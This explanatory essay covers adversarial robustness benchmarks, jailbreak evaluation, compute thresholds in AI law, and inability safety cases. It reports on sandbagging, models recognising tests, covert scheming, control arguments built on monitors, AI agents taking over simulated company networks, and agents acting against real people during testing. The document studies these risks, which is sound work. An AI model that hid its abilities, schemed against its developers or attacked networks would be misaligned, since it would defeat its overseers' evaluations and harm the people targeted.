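Researchers can have good reasons to study a problem that does not match a real threat. Restricting changes to the ball gives them an exact question with a numerical answer, which anyone can check on the same images. Rando and colleagues describe robustness inside the ball as necessary but not sufficient for robustness in general. An attacker who can make any change can also make small ones, so a model that fails against the restricted attacker will also fail against a less restricted one with the same knowledge. However, some failures are not real mistakes, because the change has altered what the image shows. A model that a company keeps private may also be harder to attack than a white-box test suggests, so a failure is better evidence about the model than about the product that contains it.

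In 2021, Croce and colleagues gave several further reasons for studying Lp robustness, including that robust models had proved useful as a starting point for learning new tasks and for interpreting what a network responds to. These uses do not require real attackers to stay within the budget.

The problem is also still unsolved. Capability benchmarks lose much of their value once models reach the top of the scale, and models are still far from the top of this one. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed a best robust accuracy of 73.71% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The network came from the 2024 study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained it with 300 million extra synthetic images. Out of 10,000 test images, it labels 9,368 correctly before the attack and 7,371 after it. An earlier version of the ranking, whose newest entry dates from February 2022, had a best score of 66.56%.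 The top score therefore rose by about seven points with the 2024 result, but had not risen further by April 2026. If people would also level off near 90%, the remaining gap is about 16 points rather than 26.

A score of 73.71% means only that nobody has yet found a successful change for that share of the images. The leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and a defence may withstand those four without being robust. *MeanSparse* (2024) added a filtering operation to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues and reported a record of 75.28% "in terms of AutoAttack accuracy", a gain of 1.57 points. Another attack, which replaced the awkward part of the calculation with an approximation, reduced the figure to 73.10%, which is 0.61 points below the original 73.71%. In July 2026 Bunzel, who ranks models by AutoAttack alone, still named MeanSparse the most robust model.

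The leaderboard's organisers try to prevent such mistakes by restricting which defences can enter. A model must give the same output each time, have gradients that an attack can follow, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to run. The organisers also accept results from attacks designed for a particular defence, which is how MeanSparse lost its record. Such attacks matter because no standard set can cover every case. Sheatsley and colleagues recombined parts of known attacks into 576 versions and found that their relative strength depended heavily on the data, model and threat model.

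Recent papers tend to describe the limits of their tests precisely. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) gives the budget as 8/255 "unless specified otherwise", names each attack, and reports a modest loss of accuracy on unaltered images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) discloses that it tested on only 25% of the CIFAR images, left out one of AutoAttack's four attacks, and got scores about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. *Auto-ART* tests models with several norms and budgets, on the grounds that a single norm can hide the worst failures. These details let a reader reproduce a number or correct for a weak test, but a company cannot learn from them whether anyone attacking its product would have to stay within the budget.

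### What a certificate guarantees

Some defences come with a mathematical proof, or certificate, that no change below a certain size will alter the model's answer. This removes the worry that a better attack will come along, though only for the attacker in the proof. In randomized smoothing, the program classifies many copies of an image with random noise added to each, and gives the most common answer. The certified L2 radius is

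r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p₁ is a cautious low estimate of the winning answer's share, p₂ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's share, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. If σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Because the shares come from a sample, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, not with certainty.

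Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that users are likely to read too much into such a result. The certificate shows only that the answer will stay the same for nearby images, whether or not it is right. A classifier that labels every picture a cat would receive a certificate for every picture. If an attacker has already altered an image of a truck so that the model labels it a cat, the program may certify "cat", and the radius then measures how far the image is from being classified correctly again. In academic tests the researcher knows the true label and can discard such cases, but the operator of a deployed system usually can't.

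The certificate also depends on the norm. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers by the same amount reaches an L2 distance of 0.64 by changing each number by less than 3 levels. The certificate in the example therefore covers an L-infinity attacker only up to about 3/255, far short of the usual 8/255. Covering 8/255 this way would require an L2 radius of 1.74, and even that would not protect against the one-pixel shift of the black and white picture.

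Cullen and colleagues add that publishing certificates can help an attacker by showing where not to search for a successful change, and they recommend showing them only to people with trusted access to the model. They also argue that partial protection may not be better than none, because the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other precautions. This claim about user behavior is plausible, but they call for research on it without offering measurements. An operator who knows that every attacker is limited to the certified ball does get the proven protection, but it is hard to find a real system where anyone knows that.

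### Language models and vaguer attackers

Research has since shifted towards large language models, where studies restrict the attacker far less. In an attack known as a jailbreak, the attacker may type anything to get a forbidden answer, and some studies even let the attacker retrain the model. This is closer to what real attackers do, as Gilmer and colleagues had wanted, but Rando and colleagues argue that the field lost a good deal in the shift.

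An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label changes, but with a language model someone has to decide whether the answer is harmful. Non-experts may be unable to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work. Researchers often leave the decision to another language model, which can be wrong or can itself be fooled by the attack. If a developer built the same judge into the defence and blocked everything it considered harmful, the defence would get a perfect score even if it let through harmful answers that the judge had missed.

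The worst case is also harder to find in text than in images. A program can adjust pixels slightly to increase the error, but words do not change by small steps. Rando and colleagues reported in 2025 that people still found better attacks on language models than automated methods did, whereas for images the automated attacks had long been stronger. A defence that survives an automated test may therefore have faced a weak attacker. Companies also update their models without notice, so another researcher may be unable to repeat the test on the same system.

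Rando and colleagues want each paper to make clear whether it studies a real vulnerability or tries to advance scientific understanding, so that readers can judge it accordingly. Showing that a widely used model gives out dangerous information can be valuable even if nobody can define "harmful" exactly. For scientific understanding, they recommend narrow, formal problems like the ball, and they warn that if the field can't make progress on those, it has little hope of making progress on vaguer ones.

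They also report the view that preventing jailbreaks may be easier, because an image classifier has to label every picture correctly, while a defence against jailbreaks only has to prevent one kind of behaviour in any context. If so, a decade of slow progress against pixel attacks is a poor guide to how well developers can stop jailbreaks.

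## Training compute as a legal stand-in for what an AI model can do

Image researchers represent an attacker by a pixel budget, a number that anyone can check, and lawmakers have treated AI models in a similar way. They wanted to place extra duties on the most capable models, but nobody can test a model before it exists. They therefore chose to use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because developers know it in advance. In doing so, lawmakers assumed that more training compute makes a model more capable.

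### Counting the operations

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. Its parameters are the numbers that determine its predictions, and the training program keeps adjusting them to reduce the errors. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more when the program works out the adjustment. This gives the usual estimate of training compute C for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

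C ≈ 6 × N × D

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so its estimated training compute is 6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

One can also estimate training compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B would have required 200,000 such chips for a week, and more in practice, because chips rarely reach full speed. A company that rents out the chips can make this calculation without seeing the model or its data.

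When a model uses only some of its parameters at a time, the formula's result depends on whether N includes all of them. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if N includes only the parameters in use and 6.0 × 10²⁵ if it includes all of them. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ lies between the two. The lower figure is closer to the number of operations the chips performed, but the computer scientist Sara Hooker complained in 2024 that no policy specified how to count such models.

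The evidence linking compute to ability comes from experiments on scaling laws, which show that models' errors in predicting text shrink in a regular way as training compute increases. Heim and Koessler describe a chain of three correlations, from compute to prediction error, from error to ability, and from ability to risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

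### The thresholds in law

| Law | Threshold (operations) | Main duties above it | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | The Commission can amend it |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government, report security measures and the results of safety tests | The Commerce Department was to replace it with its own criteria |
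| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model and report critical incidents | A state agency recommends changes every year from 2027, and the legislature decides |

California also requires covered developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as well.

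The European threshold works differently from the American ones. The AI Act treats a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 51*, training above 10²⁵ operations creates only a presumption that a model has such capabilities, which the provider can try to disprove. In California, the operation count is part of the definition of a frontier model, so showing that a model is weak does not change its classification.

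Providers in the EU must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that they will cross it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission's guidelines justify the early notice on the grounds that large training runs require planning, since developers reserve the chips long before training starts.

### Fewer operations for the same ability

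A fixed compute threshold corresponds to a fixed level of ability only if the compute needed to reach that level stays the same. It has fallen each year because developers have found better designs, data and training methods. In 2024 Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in predicting text had halved about every eight months, which means it fell to roughly a third each year. If it fell to exactly a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁵ operations in late 2023 would take 1/27 of that, about 3.7 × 10²³, in late 2026.

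The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a halving every five months to one every 14 months. After three years, matching the older model would take between 1/147 and 1/6 of the original compute. Even at the slower rate, a developer could match it while staying well below the threshold.

A later study, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025), disputes the idea that efficiency improves at a single yearly rate. Earlier work had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tested some improvements on small models, took estimates for others from the literature, and could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest came from changes that help more as training runs get larger, above all the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, the factor of 27 may be too high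 for small developers but about right for the large ones the laws target.

Developers can also transfer ability from one model to another through distillation, in which a large "teacher" model generates examples or answers and a smaller "student" trains on them. The AI Act's recitals, which explain its articles, suggest counting the operations used to generate such data. But generating a token takes only about two operations per parameter. Generating a trillion tokens with Llama 3.1 405B would add about 8 × 10²³ operations to a student's total, 2% of what it took to train the teacher. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes distillation as a way to keep capable models below regulatory thresholds. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 already addressed this by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more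 than $5 million.

The training count also leaves out the computation used when people run the model. A user can have a model write out long chains of reasoning, or generate a hundred answers and keep the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could become as powerful this way as models above it. Older models stop improving after a while, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might not benefit from most of a 100,000-fold increase, but newer systems have kept improving over a 10,000-fold increase. Adding this computation to the legal count would create a different problem, because a model's status would depend on how each customer used it. The same model could be exempt for a customer who wants quick answers and regulated for one who pays for long ones.

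In September 2025 Epoch AI inferred, without published figures from OpenAI, that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a less capable model released six months earlier. Epoch thought OpenAI had found that it got more improvement per dollar from the later stages of training, which develop a model's reasoning, and so had applied much more of this training to a smaller base model. Epoch expected training compute to rise again with later models. Both models very probably took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train, so the European filter would have covered them. But a law with a compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 and exempted the more capable GPT-5.

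### Is a crude filter good enough?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Hooker predicted that compute thresholds would probably fail to reduce risk and objected that no government had justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over any other number. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says 10²⁵ was meant to capture the most advanced models of the time, but that purpose does not tie the number to any danger that begins there. The American threshold for biological models supports Hooker's point, since at least one model soon exceeded it sixfold and she saw no sign that the model was clearly riskier than earlier ones.

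Much of her evidence consists of small models beating large ones. Llama 3 8B, for example, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But the laws count operations, and Meta trained Llama 3 8B on far more text, about 15 trillion tokens against Falcon's 3.5 trillion. By the formula, Llama 3 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations and Falcon 180B about 3.8 × 10²⁴, only about five times as many. That is still a large error for a proxy, but much smaller than the 22-fold gap in parameters.

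Hooker also pointed to gains that developers make after the main training run, using little extra compute. Studies have put these gains at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times more training compute. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the European threshold, could therefore perform like one trained with between 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Heim and Koessler, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, accepted most of these facts but drew a different conclusion. In their view, a compute threshold should decide only which models get a closer look, and the results of that look, including direct tests of dangerous capabilities, should decide which safety measures the developer has to take. Such a filter can be inaccurate as long as the closer look places little burden on developers. It also has to work early so that a developer can, for instance, protect a model from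 theft during training, before anyone can test its capabilities. Compute is also hard to fake, because training the same design with less of it usually produces a worse model, whereas a developer can lower a benchmark score on purpose. They estimated the computing cost of a 10²⁵ run at about $7 million, so the threshold would also spare most universities and small companies.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) defends the thresholds on similar grounds, as a simple but imprecise way to pre-select models for closer review. The argument works for models that the filter catches unnecessarily, because the review can clear them. It works less well for dangerous models that the filter misses, because nobody then reviews them. Only the first error is conservative in the sense used for the reactor calculation.

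DeepSeek's models show how the second error can happen. In January 2025 the company released R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, and reported that it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. If training V3 took 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, the added reasoning stage would have had to take more than twice that much compute to bring R1's total above 10²⁵. A model close to the frontier could therefore have fallen outside the European presumption less than a year after Heim and Koessler wrote.

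They had expected the relationship between compute and risk to change gradually, and they advised regulators to count only the main training run. Later stages usually took about 1% as much compute, and at most 14% in the large cases they knew of. By 2025 this advice was out of date. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, reported that compute in the main run had become less closely correlated with ability. It recommended counting all computation that directly contributes to adjusting the released model's parameters. Heim and his three co-authors remark that a year earlier their recommendations would probably have been different.

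Other evidence since 2024 supports using compute thresholds. Hooker had noted that no released model met the American criterion, which made it seem to have no practical effect. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10²⁶ operations and 165 above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Leading companies have continued to spend heavily on training, so a compute count still separates them from almost everyone else. Erben and colleagues, despite their doubts, judged compute the best proxy available before a model's release. They want regulators to use it to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than to track a fixed level of ability. A threshold that 165 models have passed would not identify those 10 to 20, even after discounting the older models in that total.

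Hooker's own proposal, which would deal with the growing numbers, is a threshold set each year at a percentile of the models released, combined with an index of several measures of risk. But a developer planning a model could not know whether the rules would apply, because that would depend on what its competitors released.

### Rebuttal, designation and amendment in the EU

The AI Act allows for errors in the count in three ways. First, a provider whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the July 2025 guidelines require the provider to argue from the model's capabilities. This corrects for large but weak models, and their providers have an incentive to use it.

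The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. It has to consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, including the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider can request a reassessment six months after the decision. If the provider of a small but dangerous model does not come forward, designation is the only remedy, and it depends on officials or scientists noticing the model. Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026) reports that in February 2026 an internal Commission document gave low priority to further rules on the designation criteria. The criteria in the annex still apply without those rules.

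The Commission can also change the number itself through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. Article 51 requires it to do so "when necessary" for the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The article mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons, but sets no date or formula. The EU's Digital Services Act is more specific about when its own threshold must change. It places extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10% of the population, and requires the Commission to adjust that number to restore the proportion if the population changes by 5% or more.

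Without a formula, it isn't clear whether the AI threshold should go up or down. Suppose that 10²⁵ was the right number in late 2023. If the aim is to cover every model with the abilities that 10²⁵ operations produced then, the threshold should have fallen threefold each year, to about 3.7 × 10²³ by late 2026. If the aim is to cover only the leading models, it should have risen with the size of the largest training runs. Heim and Koessler put that growth at fourfold a year, which gives 6.4 × 10²⁶ by the same date. The two answers differ by a factor of about 1,700.

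The Act's wording supports raising the threshold, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A higher threshold makes sense for a regulator with limited staff. It may also make sense for safety if society learns to cope with older models, for example by repairing the software flaws they can find. But a model that can help someone make a weapon is no less dangerous after better models appear, and a rising threshold would exempt later models at the same level from the extra duties.

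There has also been political pressure to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on their own companies, and that the Commission would present member states with its plans for an update that September. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. In April, however, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the following months. The EU amended other parts of the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text of 27 July still set the threshold at 10²⁵.

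The Commission does not appear to have announced a successful rebuttal or a designation below the threshold by late November 2026 either. This is little evidence of how well those routes work, because its powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models began only on 2 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the first formal requests for information, which the Commission's AI Office sent on 29 August. In one set, the office asked providers about safety, security and outside evaluations of their models, which are closer to the risk than a count of training operations.

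A study by the Commission's advisers, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes a possible successor to the compute threshold. It uses a statistical method, principal components analysis, to reduce many models' scores on a varied set of benchmarks to a few numbers that capture most of the differences between the models. A regulator could use these numbers to find models that rival the leading ones with much less compute, and so measure how often the 10²⁵ threshold is wrong. The method could not replace the threshold as an early warning, because a model has no scores until it has been trained.

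The 60 scientists who can issue alerts began work only recently. The European Commission announced their appointment on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), and the panel held its second regular meeting on 23 November. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that earlier that month the AI Office briefed a separate advisory forum on recent advances in AI, covering capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research.

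## The argument that an AI system is too weak to cause severe harm

Regulators can only roughly predict a model's capabilities from its training compute. Once the model is trained, its developer can test it directly and may then argue that it is too weak to cause severe harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) outlines this inability argument, in which the system poses no unacceptable risk because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument does not depend on safeguards, unlike a control argument, in which the developer relies on filters or monitoring to restrain a capable model. It also differs from a trustworthiness argument, which relies on the model's consistent good behaviour.

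*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) called inability the simplest and best understood safety argument and observed that developers largely relied on it, openly or implicitly. Less than two years later, OpenAI could no longer make this argument about its leading model's hacking ability.

### Three assumptions

Suppose that two parents argue that their small son can't get into the garden pool on his own. The latch on the gate is 1.5 metres up, and when they asked him to touch a mark on a wall at that height, he couldn't. An inability argument for an AI system has the same form:

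1. To cause the harm, the system needs capability C.
2. The system failed at proxy tasks, which stand in for C in a test.
3. So the system lacks C and cannot cause the harm.

The first step assumes that C is necessary, but the boy doesn't need to reach the latch if there is a gap in the fence. Getting from the test to the conclusion also assumes that the proxy tasks are no harder than the real one. If the boy can't touch a mark at 1.8 metres, he may still be able to reach a latch at 1.5 metres. Finally, the testers must have drawn out the system's full ability, which the parents did not do if the boy was bored or could have fetched a chair. Even if all three assumptions hold, the parents have to repeat the test as he grows.

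If any of these assumptions is false, the argument understates the danger. When a proxy is an easier version of the real task, failing it is good evidence that a system can't do the real task, but passing it doesn't show that the system can.

### A template for cyber attack

Goemans and colleagues applied the argument to hacking. Their top-level claim is that releasing an AI model creates no unacceptable cyber risk. They list risk models under that claim, each consisting of an attacker, a type of attack and a target. In one example, a person with some technical knowledge but no expertise uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to test at least the easiest risk models. They reason that an AI model too weak to help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.

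For this example, the proxy tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string of text. The claim holds if the non-expert, with the model's help, still scores below a "cybersecurity apprentice", the next level of attacker. Testers therefore have to know how well apprentices do without the model, but volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. Goemans and colleagues also warn that a developer under commercial pressure may choose tasks that its model does badly on, and that scores on separate tasks may not show what a model can do by combining skills.

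To measure a model's full ability, testers should give it tools, improve its instructions over several rounds and train it on examples of the task. A government might still get better results by training the model on a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the capability limits low enough to leave a margin for such cases. They also thought it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that its newest model showed more signs of recognising tests than the one before. This makes a low score harder to interpret, though it does not show that the model underperformed.

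Nobody can write a test for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For new kinds of attack, the template instead requires the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and keep an emergency procedure for taking the model offline. This part depends on monitoring and response, so it is closer to a control argument than to an inability argument. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that harm might spread faster than the developer can react, and that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. A developer cannot effectively withdraw a model that it has published for anyone to copy.

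The template also calls for experiments with people, which are slow. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave hacking exercises to 157 participants between September 2025 and January 2026. Half could use leading models of 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. On the easiest complete attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants. Nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI, and most of the estimated gains on complete attacks were not statistically significant.

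This trial would give a developer's inability case only weak support. If about half of each group succeeds, chance alone can produce a difference of up to 16 percentage points between two groups of 78 people, so the trial could easily miss a smaller gain. The AI also refused requests from half of the participants who had access to it, so the trial partly measured safeguards, while an inability argument is supposed to hold without them. By the time the results appeared in May 2026, newer models had done much better in tests without human partners.

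### The simulated company networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network named The Last Ones. A model being tested starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes runs of up to 100 million tokens and a scoring system that groups the steps into nine milestones.

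AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reported that the Anthropic model was the first to finish all 32 steps. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reported that a later version of the model also completed a second network, Cooling Tower. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reported on a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

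| Reported (2026) | Network | Model | Runs that completed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None (16 of 32 steps on average) |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 (22 steps on average) |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
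| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI attached many caveats to these results. The Last Ones had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists similar limits for Zero Energy, which had automatic protection on its computers but no security team. The simulated company was small and used no cloud services, and AISI had switched off one Windows security feature. An error in the set-up also let the models reach some internal services without breaking in first, as they should have had to. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations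 on such attacks, that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

These caveats weaken the claim that the models can attack real, defended companies, but they do not show that the models can't. Failure on an undefended network would have been good evidence of inability, and after April 2026 a developer whose model had completed The Last Ones could no longer offer that evidence. The inability argument can therefore fail long before anyone shows that a model is dangerous in practice.

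A harder test that replaces one models already pass may be harder than the real task. Zero Energy separates GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, so it is useful for measuring progress. But the NCSC thinks that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, so GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is weak evidence about what the model could do to a badly run network.

A model that fails every attempt in a test may also succeed if it is run more times. If a model succeeds in one attempt in ten, and the attempts are independent, it has a 35% chance of failing ten times in a row. Someone who ran it 50 times would have a 99.5% chance of at least one success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, so a determined attacker could afford many attempts.

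Larger token budgets also raise the scores. AISI expected Claude Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond the 100 million tokens allowed in its test, and calls its December findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Testing a model's full ability can itself be dangerous. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that agents acted against real people during AISI's own testing, in one of several incidents across the sector.

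### DeepMind's case about covert aims

The cyber case broke down when models began to pass the tests. In a 2025 safety case, Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, when used inside the company, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. The most serious objection was to the first assumption, that the harm requires the capability.

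*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, sets out the argument in two branches, either of which would be sufficient. To cause severe harm, a model with bad aims would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and the circumstances it is running in. Tests on proxy tasks indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked enough of one or the other.

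This structure gives some protection against a bad test. If each of the two findings has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, both are wrong only 1% of the time. But the conclusion also depends on the premise that severe harm requires both abilities, and testing Gemini cannot support that premise.

DeepMind defended the premise by comparing the model with the company's employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need similar skill. The reviewers, six people who each worked about one day a week for three months, found no formal analysis or worked examples behind this comparison. They offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone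 an estimated $2 billion or more. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

Nobody had to hide anything to cause either failure. The CrowdStrike failure contradicts DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Knight Capital is a weaker example because it lost less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both failures were accidents, so DeepMind could reply that its case was about deliberate, covert harm. But if ordinary checks miss a disastrous accidental change, they offer little assurance against a deliberate one. DeepMind could still plausibly claim that deliberate severe harm usually requires stealth, but that claim allows for exceptions, so it would not support the conclusion that Gemini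 could not cause such harm.

### What the tests covered

The reviewers could not tell exactly which system the case was about. The tests examined a language model, but a company uses a model together with tools, stored memory, instructions, access rules, monitors and human supervisors. DeepMind had published no description of this larger system, so the reviewers drew up their own, with 11 components, and said the tests covered one of them. Memory and instructions can give the model information about its surroundings that it lacks by itself, so a low score for the model alone may not apply to the system in use.

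The setting was just as unclear. "Internal deployment" could mean deployment within DeepMind alone or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and makes products that billions of people use. The safeguards needed depend heavily on which one is meant.

The reviewers found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly on these particular tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities in real use. Of the five stealth tests, two meaningfully supported DeepMind's conclusion and two gave weak evidence against it. The awareness tests recorded only what the model did, so they could not distinguish a model that doesn't understand its situation from one that understands it but doesn't act on it. DeepMind also had not shown that the model was trying its best.

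The reviewers say that engineers of systems capable of severe harm typically have to demonstrate a failure probability of around one in a billion. No AI developer could meet this standard by testing, because showing it at 95% confidence would take about three billion independent trials without a failure. The reviewers conclude that a developer also needs other evidence, such as how it controls changes to the model and who has the authority to stop a deployment. Requiring this evidence is reasonable for a deployment decision, but the reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to make one or had published it as research.

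The reviewers also gave DeepMind considerable credit. The case was more explicit than most public justifications for releasing a model about its structure, its dependence on tests and the defeaters DeepMind had already found. DeepMind released the tests for others to use, and its openness made the review possible. They attributed the gaps to the state of the field, not to DeepMind alone. However, admitting the defeaters did not resolve them, and DeepMind neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

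Later work has kept the inability argument as one part of a larger case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work beside people. They reused DeepMind's case as a component, withdrew its premise about oversight and developed a separate branch on checking the agent's code. They also asked the decision-maker to show that each simplification in the argument is "true enough" for the decision at hand. Because the example is fictional, it shows how to build such a case but not whether the case would work in practice.

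### When a safety case expires

DeepMind limited its case to Gemini's "immediate successors" within four months. The reviewers thought this limit was too informal because it wasn't tied to anything measurable. They also pointed out that the case relied on the models lacking some abilities that DeepMind was working to strengthen. Planning, creativity and a grasp of what other people believe make an AI product more useful, but they also contribute to stealth.

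The reviewers want developers to state how long a case should hold and what would end it sooner. Possible triggers include a new version of the model, a jump in test scores, use by more people or for other tasks, and new information about threats. The developer would also have to collect reports of odd behaviour and near misses so that it notices when a trigger occurs.

As a rough estimate, an ability that doubles every d months will reach a dangerous level k times the present one in d × log₂ k months. In February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, close to the rate the research group METR had found for software tasks. At that rate, a case meant to last four months needs the dangerous level to be at least 1.8 times the present one.

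But the rate can change. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded AISI's trend within months of that estimate. The jump from three to six successes on The Last Ones came from a later version of one model, without a new release that would have alerted anyone. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* adds that a business often builds on another company's model, which the supplier may change without notice. The business can't apply a trigger like "new version of the model" unless the supplier agrees to announce its changes.

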